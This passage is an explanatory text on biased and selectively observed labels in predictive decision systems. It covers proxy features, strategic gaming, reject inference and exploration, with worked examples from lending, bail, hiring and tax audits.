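Suppose two people have average arrest records (A0 = 0), but one is from a heavily policed area (Z = 1) and the other is from a lightly policed area (Z = −1). The first person must have offended less to end up with the same record, so their expected future offending is −0.5, compared with 0.5 for the second. The model with both inputs predicts 0.5 for the first person and −0.5 for the second, which is correct for arrests but the wrong way round for offending. The model without Z predicts 0 for both.

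#### The theorem and the sign condition

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version. Let Y* be the true outcome, Y the label, X the features already in the model, and Z the feature or features that developers might add. (In the causal diagram of Guerdan and colleagues, Z meant facts that only a human decision-maker knows.) Let f be the best prediction of Y from X alone, and g the best prediction of Y from X and Z together. Then

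E[(g − Y*)²] − E[(f − Y*)²] = G − 2 × E[Cov(g, Y* | X)],

where G is the reduction in squared error on the label from adding Z. G can't be negative, which is why adding inputs looks safe to anyone who checks only the label. The covariance term measures whether, among people with the same X, the larger model gives higher predictions to those with higher true outcomes. If this term is negative or zero, and Z changes the predictions at all, the larger model is worse at predicting the truth. In the policing example, G is 0.125 and the covariance is −0.125, so the error on offending rises by 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.375, from 0.625 to 1.

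The formula also implies that a feature can do harm when the covariance is positive but less than half of G. A negative covariance is therefore sufficient for harm, but not necessary.

A simpler rule applies when Z is a single feature. Developers should leave Z out if, on average among people with the same X, its correlations with the label and with the truth have opposite signs. They should also leave it out if it has no such correlation with the truth but still changes the predictions. This rule assumes that the larger model's prediction is linear in Z, meaning that each extra unit of Z changes the prediction by the same amount. The assumption holds when the label and features are jointly normal, as in the example. The theorem itself doesn't need linearity, but it measures performance by squared error and assumes that both models make the best possible predictions from their inputs, so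 it doesn't account for errors from small training samples.

Developers can calculate Z's correlation with the label from their records, but usually not its correlation with the truth, so they need a theory of how the records came about. In the example, policing and offending are unrelated overall, but they are negatively correlated among people with the same number of past arrests, because a more heavily policed person reaches that number with fewer offences. In the paper's simulation, living in a heavily policed neighbourhood can also lead people to offend. Adding the neighbourhood always improves the prediction of arrests there, and it worsens the prediction of offending only when the neighbourhood's effect on offending is weak.

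There is evidence that enforcement varies in this way. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study in Seattle, where concentrating police in certain places led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. In another study they cite, speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after the researchers adjusted for actual speeding, which they estimated from the movement of mobile phones.

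#### Why independent noise is different

The sign condition can't hold if the label differs from the truth only by independent noise. Suppose that Y = Y* + S, where S is an error unrelated to any of the features, such as a clerk's random slips. Then Z has the same covariance with the label as with the truth, so the signs can't differ. The best prediction of the label is the best prediction of the truth plus the average error. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove in their supplement that additional inputs can then only help or make no difference. In the policing example, though, the error in the label is Z itself, the feature that the developers are thinking of adding.

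### Arrest records and hospital records

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrest cases from 2013 to 2019 in a large American county. They trained two models to predict re-arrest. The smaller model used age and the number of past arrests, much like many tools courts use, and the larger one also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area.

Nobody knows which of these people went on to offend, so the researchers simulated the outcomes. They set the log-odds of a future offence at −1 − age/100 + 0.5 × past arrests, and added ρ if the arrest was in a heavily policed area. Under this formula, a 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of offending if arrested elsewhere. In a heavily policed area, the chance is 21% if ρ is −1 and 67% if ρ is 1.

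The smaller model was better at identifying future offenders when ρ was negative, and the larger model was better when ρ was sufficiently positive. The real value of ρ is unknown, so the case study can't show which model a real court should use. But it turns a technical choice about inputs into a question criminologists can debate, namely whether people with the same age and record offend more or less if they come from heavily policed areas.

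The second case study used the hospital data behind the care management study, in a released version that imitates the original records to protect patients' privacy. Both models predicted medical cost. The larger model had 150 predictors, including patients' age, race, sex and past costs, while the smaller one had only the 128 that described current health. The researchers then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year, which is closer to the true outcome than the measure used in the first case study.

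The smaller model found more of these high-need patients and selected more Black patients at every programme size the researchers tried, up to about 20,000 places. The paper shows these gains only as curves, without giving numbers. The researchers also removed 22 predictors together, so the result doesn't show whether past costs or the demographic variables caused more of the harm. Still, the hospital case is the stronger evidence because the researchers didn't have to invent the outcome. A hospital that can't change the label because it has only cost data could try removing predictors instead.

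### Features that reveal a protected trait

Biased labels do more harm when the features reveal which group a person belongs to. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) made the labels in several datasets progressively more biased. The gap between groups became largest in the four datasets whose features were strong proxies for the protected trait. In two datasets with weak proxies, even the most biased labels made no significant difference.

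In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026) measured how much of the bias in a label passes into a model's predictions. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme and treated the admissions officers' scores, which ran from 4 to 20, as the truth. They then corrupted the scores by adding an average of b points to men's scores and subtracting the same amount from women's. An OpenAI language model turned each applicant's CV, essays, letters and transcripts into a list of about 1,000 numbers, and a regression predicted the corrupted scores from these numbers.

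The researchers left gender out of the inputs, but this made little difference. Using the same inputs, another model correctly identified the man in a randomly chosen man-woman pair 99.6% of the time. The researchers also created male and female versions of each application by changing names, pronouns and other cues. The estimated probability that the applicant was a man differed by 91.2 percentage points between the two versions. According to their theorem, about 91% of the 2b-point gap in the corrupted labels therefore reappeared in the predictions. When b was 2.5, a policy of admitting the top 20% would have admitted almost no women.

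With the names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender removed from the text, a model could still pick out the man 81.2% of the time from subtler patterns.

More surprisingly, the model favoured the female version of an application by 0.67 points even when the researchers trained it on the uncorrupted scores. Islev and colleagues suggest that the 1,000 numbers did not capture some qualities that admissions officers valued and that were more common among women, so the model used gender as a stand-in for them. A model with more detailed information about the applicants had virtually no bias.

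A hiring algorithm at Amazon penalised CVs containing words such as "women's". People usually blame biased hiring records, but the penalty could also have arisen because the model lacked job-relevant information correlated with gender and used those words as a stand-in. In that case, the remedy would be to add the missing information, since deleting the words would not supply it.

### When people change the feature

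People who know or guess that a feature affects a decision can change that feature. If the feature doesn't cause the outcome, changing it leaves the outcome as it was and weakens the link between the two.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes gaming, which changes the prediction but not the true outcome, from improvement, which changes the outcome for the better. A borrower who pays off a credit card has more money each month for the next loan's instalments. A borrower who fills their bank account with a cousin's money for a week before applying looks safer but isn't. The lender's records may not distinguish the two. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) cites earlier work showing that learning a rule that encourages improvement requires solving a causal problem, namely finding out which features affect the outcome.

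#### A model of gaming

*Strategic Classification* (2015) treated the problem as a game in which the organisation chooses a rule and people then respond to it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, developed a version that they could estimate from data. In the simplest case, a person has a natural level n of some behaviour, and the rule pays them β for each unit they display. Displaying x instead of n costs them ½ × c × (x − n)², so small changes are cheap and large ones expensive. They do best by choosing

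x = n + β/c.

Gaming does harm mainly when c differs between people. If c were the same for everyone, everyone's behaviour would shift by the same amount and the organisation could subtract it. Suppose that β is 2, and that changing the behaviour is hard for one person (c = 1) and easy for another (c = 0.2). If their natural levels are 12 and 5, they will display 14 and 15. The rule then ranks them in the wrong order, and the organisation can't tell how much of either number comes from gaming.

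#### The experiment in Kenya

In Kenya, lenders offer small loans through phone apps and assess applicants partly by how they use their phones. Björkegren and colleagues cite a press report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's rule, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. To study such behaviour, they built an app that recorded phone use and gave it to 1,557 people in Nairobi. Regulations prevented them from making loans, so the app instead paid people it classified as having a certain characteristic, such as a high income.

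In the first stage, the researchers paid people to change one behaviour at a time, such as the number of texts they sent, to estimate the cost of changing each. Calls were about 14 times as costly to change as texts. The researchers then compared a standard rule, which assumed that people would not change their behaviour, with a "strategy-robust" rule that allowed for gaming. For income, the standard rule paid 0.625 US cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. Given the estimated costs, the model implies that people would make about one more call and send about 11 fewer texts a week. The robust rule kept most of the reward for calls but cut the deduction for texts to 0.107 cents.

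Some participants knew only what the app was trying to guess, while others saw the full rule and had a calculator to work out their earnings. Across all the characteristics, disclosing the standard rule raised its typical error by 23%, from $3.78 to $4.64. The disclosed robust rule had an error of $4.13, 9.3% above the undisclosed standard rule. The robust rule was slightly less accurate on data from weeks when nobody had a reason to game the rule, so its advantage depends on people gaming it.

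The experiment is limited evidence about lending. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so even the undisclosed rules predicted income poorly. People also responded less neatly than the model assumes. When they couldn't see the rule, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction that lost them money, compared with 26% when they could see it. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) cites this variability in criticising theories that depend on everybody being perfectly strategic. But the comparison between the two rules doesn't depend on that assumption, because the researchers measured how each performed with real participants.

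Outside the laboratory, people also respond by hiding things. An earlier version of the paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), cites a study in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, apparently to seem poorer. In Colombia, after local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for benefits, manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

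### Whether to leave out a suspect feature

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues advise particular caution about features that don't seem directly relevant to the risk. They argue that such features often add little to predictions of the true outcome and may worsen those predictions or widen disparities. Their advice is sensible when the label is known to be faulty and no better one exists, but leaving a feature out can discard useful information.

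In the policing example, if the court could train its model on offending itself, adding policing to past arrests would reduce the avoidable error from 0.125 to 0. The model would give policing a weight of −0.5, because the same arrest record implies less offending in a heavily policed area. The faulty label led the model to give policing a positive weight instead.

A compromise is to include the feature in training and then neutralise it when scoring. The court could fit the model with Z and then score everyone as if they lived in an area with average policing. The prediction would become 0.5 × A0, and the average squared error on offending would be 0.25. This is lower than the error from leaving Z out (0.625) or using it normally (1), although past arrests still reflect past policing. Islev and colleagues tried a similar method on their applications, averaging each person's predictions as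 a man and as a woman, but it was less successful. The model had been using gender to make up for missing information, so removing gender's influence unfairly penalised women.

Islev and colleagues got better results by choosing the features from scratch. They drew up 396 relevant measures with the admissions staff, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendations, and had language models score every application on them. This method admitted the most gender-balanced and best-qualified classes of all the methods they compared, at every level of bias. The test favoured this method, though, because the "true" scores came from the same admissions process that supplied the criteria. A biased label can still distort the weights. If women do more public service and the label is biased against women, the model may give public service too little weight.

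Björkegren and colleagues object to leaving out some of the features that people can game and keeping the rest, because this treats every behaviour as either impossible or effortless to change, when most can be changed with some effort. Their rule reduces a feature's weight according to how easily people can change it. Frankel and Kartik, in *Improving Information*, also study rules that give manipulable data less weight. They point out that an organisation using such a rule will be tempted to raise the weight again. People have less reason to game a feature that carries little weight, so it looks more reliable than it would be if the organisation relied on it more.

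An organisation that can measure the target outcome for even a small random sample can use that data to answer these questions instead of relying on theory. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues note that a sample too small to train a model may still be large enough to choose its features. The lender could extend its telephone survey to borrowers who defaulted, and check whether its model predicts hardship better when it includes postcodes.

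## Selective labels: outcomes seen only for some people

The invented lender never learns whether the 400 people it refuses each month would have repaid, so its records contain selective labels. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), in which Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues used the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the defendant is released. Liu and colleagues point out that release often depends on two decisions, because the judge sets a bail amount and the defendant then pays it or doesn't. Outcomes may therefore be missing for people the judge thought dangerous or for people who couldn't afford bail.

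In medicine, the selective labels problem is called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. Nobody learns how many of the patients who don't get the definitive test have the disease, so a cheaper screening test may look more or less accurate than it is. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further cases in child welfare, hiring, financial auditing, social media moderation and wildlife conservation.

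Organisations sometimes fill in missing outcomes with assumed ones. When banks train a new fraud model, they commonly count every account application the old model blocked as a confirmed fraud, although nobody can check whether it was. In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) simulated this practice using more than 500,000 applications to a large retail bank. By the bank's own figures, its models would have been flagging about 5% of honest applicants. After several rounds of training, the models were actually flagging about 30% of honest older applicants.

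### How much the missing outcomes leave open

Each month the lender accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of those 600, or 5%, default. Its records don't show how many of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted if they had received loans. If none would have, the default rate among all 1,000 applicants would be 3%. If all 400 would have, it would be 43%. The records are compatible with any rate in that range. Another ten years of the same records wouldn't narrow the range much, because its width, 40 percentage points, is the share of applicants the lender refuses.

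Nobody at the lender would believe either extreme. Its credit manager might guess that the refused applicants would default at one to three times the rate of accepted applicants, or 5% to 15%. That would mean 20 to 60 defaults among the 400 refused, and a default rate of 5% to 9% among all 1,000 applicants.

| Assumed default rate among the 400 refused | Default rate among all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 3% to 43% |
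| One to six times the accepted rate | 5% to 15% |
| One to three times the accepted rate | 5% to 9% |
| The same as the accepted rate | 5% |

The lender's data are the same in every row. The range narrows from 40 points to 4 only because of the credit manager's guess, so the narrower range is no more trustworthy than that guess.

*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) offers some evidence about the size of the multiple. It argues that refused applicants are riskier than accepted ones as long as the lender's scores are better than random, which supports the lower limit. For the upper limit, it has unusual data from Kreditech, a German company that granted 1,967 small consumer loans without scoring the applicants. These borrowers defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of those Kreditech had accepted in the usual way.

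That group included both people Kreditech would have accepted and people it would have refused. The company refused about 31% of the applicants it did score. If it would have refused the same share of this group, those people defaulted at about 3.2 times the rate of accepted applicants. That multiple is slightly above the credit manager's limit, and at the invented lender it would imply a default rate of 9.4% among all applicants. Another lender's multiple could easily be different, since it depends on how good the scores are and how many people the lender turns away.

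A more careful analyst would make the assumption separately for each kind of applicant. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) assumes a limit on how far the default rate of refused applicants can differ from that of accepted applicants with the same recorded features, and calculates the resulting range of conclusions. Other data can help set the limits, such as whether the refused applicants defaulted on credit they got elsewhere.

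Rambachan and colleagues tried this on personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. Changing the assumed limits substantially changed which applicants looked risky. A conventional analysis suggested that a benchmark credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes, so they calculated how much the refused applicants would have to differ from the accepted ones for that gap to disappear. The bank still has to judge whether a difference of that size is plausible, but that is easier than working out what the refused applicants would have done.

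### Reasons in the file and reasons only a person saw

Whether the lender can get a single estimate instead of a range depends on why it refused people. Suppose first that its loan officers use only what is in the applicant's file, and that the only relevant fact in the file is whether the applicant has a steady job. They accept 500 of the 600 applicants with steady jobs, and 20 of those 500 (4%) default. They accept 100 of the 400 applicants without steady jobs, and 10 of those 100 (10%) default.

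Reweighting lets each accepted borrower stand for all the applicants with the same recorded features. A borrower with a steady job stands for 600/500 = 1.2 applicants, and one without stands for 400/100 = 4. The estimated number of defaults among all 1,000 is

1.2 × 20 + 4 × 10 = 64,

or 6.4%. The plain figure of 5% is too low because people without steady jobs make up 40% of applicants but only a sixth of borrowers. This is selection bias of the correctable kind. The correction needs two assumptions, though.

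One is that the outcomes are "missing at random", a term from statistics that doesn't mean the lender chose people by lot. It means that among people with the same recorded features, those the lender refused would have defaulted as often as those it accepted:

P(Y = 1 | X, D = 0) = P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1),

where Y on the left is the outcome they would have had with a loan. The other assumption, called overlap, is that the lender accepted at least some people of every kind. If it had accepted nobody without a steady job, there would be no borrower to stand for the 400.

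Suppose an officer hears that an applicant expects to lose shifts next month, and refuses the loan without writing this down. This is confounding, because the unrecorded fact also affects repayment. If the 300 refused applicants without steady jobs would have defaulted at 20% instead of 10%, the true rate among all 1,000 would be 9.4%. The lender's files would be the same in either case, so no calculation on them can distinguish 9.4% from 6.4%. In general, selection based on unrecorded facts can't be corrected without information from outside the files.

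Unrecorded reasons are common even in well-documented businesses. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of staff who reject an applicant with a good score because of a court judgment for debt that isn't among the model's inputs. A lender may also lose the right to use a feature its old scores depended on, perhaps because of a new privacy law. Rambachan and colleagues note that some applicants turn down the terms a bank offers, for reasons that may be related to whether they would have repaid.

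Both assumptions are hard to satisfy at once. A fully automatic lender with a fixed cut-off comes close to satisfying the first, because the reasons for its refusals are all on file, but it breaks the second because it never lends to anyone on the wrong side of the cut-off. Human officers disagree with one another and so accept some applicants of most kinds, but they often disagree because of things they didn't record, which breaks the first. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections often fail even when everything relevant is recorded. They propose using cases on which experts consistently agree to fill in some of the missing labels. If experienced officers nearly always refuse a certain kind of applicant, for example, the lender could treat such people as likely defaulters.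 This is reasonable if the officers are right, but the lender can't tell from their agreement alone whether they are right or share a prejudice.

Hidden selection can help the people whom past decision-makers disliked. Suppose loan officers distrust applicants from one town and accept only those who are especially impressive on the telephone. The borrowers from that town then default less often than borrowers from elsewhere with identical files, and a model trained on the outcomes rates everyone from the town as safer. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call this "bias reversal". In their baseline model, the more biased the decision-maker is against a group, the more the algorithm favours it. The effect depends on the label being an outcome such as default rather than the officers' own decisions.

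### Filling in outcomes for refused applicants

Lenders use the term "reject inference" for methods that guess how refused applicants would have behaved. The simplest method is to train a model on accepted borrowers, score the refused applicants, label those above a certain risk as defaulters and the rest as good payers, and train a second model on everyone. This adds no new information about the refused applicants, so the second model inherits the first model's mistakes about them.

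Parcelling is a little more cautious. The lender sorts refused applicants into bands by score and assumes a default rate for each band. If 6% of accepted borrowers in one band default, the lender might label 12% of the refused applicants in that band as defaulters, since officers presumably had reasons to refuse them. Kozodoi and colleagues explain that this can work when officers used unrecorded facts, provided the lender guesses the right increase. The increase is the credit manager's multiple again, but it is now hidden in the training data, where later users of the model are unlikely to notice it.

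Economists often use a method based on James Heckman's 1979 work. It fits one equation for whether the lender accepts an applicant and another for whether the borrower defaults, and lets the unexplained parts of the two be correlated. A negative correlation would mean that people who were more likely to be accepted than the first equation predicts were also more likely to repay than the second predicts, as they would be if loan officers had useful private information. The version for yes-or-no outcomes assumes that the unexplained parts follow a normal distribution, and researchers can't use the data to check this directly for people who never got a loan.

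Kozodoi and colleagues tested reject inference using rare data, the outcomes of loans that a lender had approved at random, and found that it had only "modest potential" to improve a credit model. Their own method, which adds labels for selected refused applicants and uses one kind of model for labelling and another for scoring, beat the alternatives but did not fully solve the problem. Trying to remove all of the bias was a mistake because the corrections added noise, which beyond a certain point did more harm than the remaining bias. If outcomes are missing at random, models such as logistic regression may need no correction.

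Correcting the evaluation was more useful. A test on accepted borrowers makes a model look too good, so a lender that relies on it may choose the wrong acceptance rate. Kozodoi and colleagues repeatedly filled in refused applicants' outcomes at random, based on prior estimates of their risk, and averaged the model's measured performance. Using this method to set the acceptance rate raised profit by about 8%. They also found that testing reject inference on previously accepted borrowers, as most earlier research had done, gives misleading results. Published successes of reject inference therefore deserve some suspicion unless the researchers had outcomes for people the lender would normally refuse.

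### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more defendants than others. Lakkaraju and colleagues used this in a method they called contraction. Suppose that a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and 12 of them fail to return to court. A strict judge with similar cases releases 80, of whom 9 fail to return. To test a model, the method takes the 90 people the lenient judge released and removes the 10 that the model rates riskiest. If 6 of those 10 failed to return, jailing all 10 would have left 80 people free and 6 failures, 3 fewer than the strict judge had at the same release rate.

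Every outcome in this calculation is on record. What the lenient judge noticed about the defendants doesn't matter, provided that the two judges' cases are alike. However, the method can test only policies at least as strict as the most lenient judge. It counts the 10 people that judge jailed as jailed under the model too, even though they might include some of the people the model rates as lowest risk.

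In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied bail decisions in more than 500,000 New York City cases that began with arrests between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on the released defendants, mainly to predict failure to return to court, the risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law. Because the courts had assigned cases to judges almost at random, they could use differences between judges to compare the model with human decisions. In one policy simulation, following the model's ranking would have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the jailing rate by up to 41.9% without an increase in crime. The study used "crime" as a general term for the outcomes it counted, including failure to return to court.

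Contraction alone cannot produce these numbers. A policy that re-ranks all the defendants would release some people the judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. "Up to" marks an upper limit, since a real court would not follow a model in every case. The evidence that judges often misjudge risk is stronger than the evidence for any particular reduction in crime.

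In simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. These results address the objection that the judges were pursuing aims other than the model's, such as preventing violence or treating racial groups equally. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Rambachan later examined New York judges with a method meant to identify prediction mistakes, and estimated that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes about defendants' risk of misconduct. The estimate does not establish whether most of the judges do.

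When several people make similar decisions, differences between their choices can help estimate missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the assignment of a decision-maker as an instrumental variable, which affects whether an outcome is recorded but does not otherwise influence it. If a lender assigns applications to officers at random, one officer may refuse an applicant similar to someone another officer accepted, so the two can be compared. This comparison is impossible for the kinds of applicants whom every officer refuses, and these are the cases where a lender most needs help.

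#### Exact answers and ranges from a trial

A randomised trial can settle some questions even when outcomes are missing. Suppose a lender randomly divides 2,000 applicants into two groups of 1,000. Officers working alone accept 600 of the first group, of whom 570 repay. Officers with a model's advice accept 620 of the second, of whom 592 repay. Because the split was random, each group contains about the same number of people who would repay. The officers with advice therefore refused about 22 fewer people who would have repaid, even though nobody knows how many such applicants were refused in either group.

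*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proves a general version of this result. It assumes that a person's outcome depends only on the decision they received, not on how it was made or on decisions about other people. The trial can therefore measure how much advice changes the quality of human decisions, with only sampling error, while a human still makes every decision.

Selective labels make it impossible to measure exactly how a model would do on its own. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls facing this problem as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed whether the model was right to reject someone the loan officers had accepted, but there were no such records for people the officers had refused and the model would have accepted.

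D'Amour calls these refused applicants the "ambiguous set". Suppose a model would accept 650 of the invented lender's applicants, 560 of whom the officers accepted and 90 of whom they refused. If 22 of the 560 defaulted, the default rate among the model's 650 choices lies between 3.4% and 17.2%. This range is wide, but the uncertainty comes from only 90 of the 400 refused applicants. So a model that mostly agrees with the officers is much easier to evaluate than one that would greatly change who gets credit, even though the second may be more useful.

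Results from both arms of a trial can reduce the ambiguity, because one group of officers may have lent to applicants like those the other group refused. D'Amour shows that the resulting range is narrower than the one from Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, which compares the model only with the most lenient decision-maker.

### Fairness and accuracy with outcomes missing

Missing outcomes also make it hard to tell whether a model treats groups equally. One common standard, equality of opportunity, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan regardless of group. A lender that checks this only on accepted borrowers will always pass, since everyone in the sample got a loan. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that for two other standards, too, equality among accepted people does not guarantee equality among all applicants.

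Filling in the missing outcomes introduces a different error. Suppose a lender wants to know whether two groups are equally likely to repay, and its estimates of the repayment rate among refused people are 10 percentage points too low in both groups. If it refuses half of one group and a fifth of the other, the error lowers the first group's overall estimated rate by 5 points and the second's by 2. Two groups that repay at the same rate would then appear to differ by 3 points, even though the estimates for refused people were equally wrong in both.

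Even with selective labels, it is possible to show that some models are less accurate or less fair than they could be. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study the fairness–accuracy frontier in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. A model is on the frontier if no alternative using the same inputs is at least as accurate for both groups, at least as fair, and strictly better on at least one of these measures. This matters under American employment law because an employer may have to abandon a selection method that harms a protected group if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate purposes with less harm.

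For their main result on unrestricted selection, they measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by how similar the groups' rates of positive decisions are. This kind of fairness depends only on the decisions, so the missing outcomes affect only accuracy. The assumption most favorable to the existing model is that it is right about everyone whose outcome is missing. If an alternative is still more accurate for both groups and no less fair under this assumption, it is better whatever the missing outcomes are.

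For example, suppose that an existing model and an alternative disagree about 100 applicants in one group. Officers lent to 70 of them, and the alternative is right about 60 of those and the existing model about 10. Even if the existing model is right about all 30 applicants whose outcomes are missing, it is right about only 40 in total, against 60 for the alternative. If the same is true in the other group and the alternative is no less fair, the organisation does not need the missing outcomes to choose between the models. But if officers had lent to only 40 of the 100, and the alternative had been right about 35 of those, the existing model could have been right about as many as 65, and the comparison would not have shown which model was more accurate.

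When every model's losses are uncertain, Liu, Molinari and Velez can still describe the set of points that might lie on the frontier. To locate the frontier exactly, or to use other measures of fairness and accuracy, they need outcomes to be missing at random and overlap to hold. Even their result for unrestricted selection requires some recorded outcomes, both good and bad, for every type of applicant. A lender with a strict cut-off has no outcomes for applicants beyond it, so none of these results apply to its data.

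### Exploration

Exploration means making some decisions partly at random to learn outcomes that would otherwise be missing. Suppose the invented lender doesn't explore and accepts only people whose estimated risk is below 8%. Each month, the people it refuses include 100 with no credit history, whose risk its model estimates at 12% when it is actually 4%. The lender never lends to them, so it never sees repayments that would show the estimate is too high, and retraining the model on accepted borrowers provides no direct evidence about them.

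If the mistake ran the other way, with an estimate of 4% and a true risk of 12%, the lender would make the loans and eventually notice its losses. A lender with a fixed cut-off therefore tends to discover when its risk estimates are too low, but it may never discover when they are too high, because it doesn't see whether the people it turned away would have repaid. As Valdrighi and colleagues note, Kilbertus and colleagues showed in 2020 that decision-makers who learn from selective labels must make some random choices to avoid making bias worse.

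Suppose the lender now gives each applicant it would otherwise refuse a 5% chance of a loan. It makes about 20 extra loans a month, or 240 a year, and each of these borrowers represents 20 refused applicants. Both assumptions behind reweighting now hold by design, because every kind of applicant has some chance of a loan and officers' private knowledge doesn't affect the random selection. If 24 of the 240 default, the estimated default rate among refused applicants is 10%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. The default rate among all applicants is then between about 5.5% and 8.5%. This range is slightly narrower than the credit manager's and doesn't depend on the manager's guess.

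The extra loans cost the lender money. Suppose it earns £80 on each loan that is repaid and loses £920 on each default, so it breaks even at a default rate of 8%. If the refused applicants default at a rate of 10%, it loses an average of £20 on each exploratory loan, or £4,800 a year. Its ordinary loans earn an average of £30 each, or £216,000 a year in total, so exploration costs about 2% of its profit. If the refused applicants default at a rate of 15% instead, exploration costs £16,800, or nearly 8% of its profit.

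However, the lender might discover that it can lend profitably to applicants with no credit history. If their true default rate were 4%, lending to all 1,200 of them in a year would earn £48,000. But only about 60 of the 240 exploratory loans would go to these applicants, and if two of the 60 defaulted, the true rate could still be anywhere from under 1% to over 11%. Although uniform random acceptance measures an average well, it is rather slow to find the groups that differ from that average, and lending to those groups is often where the profit is.

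*Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration*, by Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, proposes a more selective form of exploration, which accepts some of the people the current rule would refuse but limits how far the decision-maker departs from that rule. *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), by Li, Raymond and Bergman, applies a related idea to choosing applicants for interview. A firm learns about candidates mainly by interviewing them, so a conventional model favours people who resemble the firm's past successes. The paper's algorithm raises the scores of candidates whose quality is uncertain, because they might turn out to be very good and interviewing them would be informative either way.

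The researchers tested the exploring algorithm on applications for professional jobs at a large American company. Candidates picked by it or by a conventional model were more likely to be hired than those picked by the company's screeners. But the conventional model selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the screeners did, while the exploring algorithm increased the diversity of the candidates. The company had not interviewed everyone the algorithms chose, so the evaluation also had a selective-labels problem, and being hired is only a proxy for doing the job well. Still, the study is a good reason to doubt that exploring requires accepting worse candidates.

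The United States Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can observe missing outcomes more directly, because its National Research Program audits returns chosen at random. Its ordinary audits reveal unpaid tax only on returns the agency already found suspicious. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues used the random audits in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023). They estimated race from names and places of residence, because the IRS doesn't record it, and found that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

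Most of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers on low incomes. The researchers used the results of random audits to estimate what a different selection rule would have found. Selecting the claimants who had under-reported the most tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers, but trying to minimise the number of audits that found nothing tended to lead to higher rates. The researchers could not have made this comparison from records of ordinary audits alone, because those records contain few results for the people a different rule would have chosen.

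### Objections to randomising

Random decisions can seriously hurt people. A court that releases a defendant to learn what happens exposes other people to a risk that the judge would otherwise have prevented. A borrower who defaults on an exploratory loan ends up with a damaged credit record and may face debt collectors. An honest taxpayer loses days to a random audit. Most of these people haven't agreed to be part of an experiment, and the benefits go largely to the organisation or to future applicants. One can also object on principle that someone facing jail is entitled to a decision based on the facts of the case rather than on chance.

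The usual reply is to randomise only near the threshold. The hypothetical lender has little reason to think that an applicant with an estimated risk of 8.2% is worse than one with 7.8%, so choosing between them at random is not very unfair to either. It also costs little, because loans near the break-even point lose little on average. But the lender learns nothing about people far from the threshold, such as the applicants with no credit history if the model had put their risk at 20%. The lender could move the threshold outwards as results came in, though it would have to wait two years for each step.

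An organisation can also limit the stakes. The lender could offer exploratory borrowers £200 instead of £2,000, and a tax agency could begin with a short letter instead of a full audit. But the results of a smaller decision may not carry over to a larger one, since someone who can repay £200 may be unable to repay £2,000. In Britain, the FCA's affordability rules would apply to exploratory loans too, so a lender could not ignore signs that a borrower would suffer hardship.

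Compensation would move some of the burden back to the organisation that benefits. A tax agency could pay people for the time a random audit takes. A lender could promise not to report defaults on exploratory loans to credit bureaus. But if borrowers knew this in advance, they would have less reason to repay, and their outcomes would no longer show how ordinary borrowers behave. Forgiving the debt afterwards, without announcing it beforehand, would be better, but the lender could probably do this only once before people came to expect it. No such payment makes up for a violent crime, and the victim would not have been a party to the arrangement.

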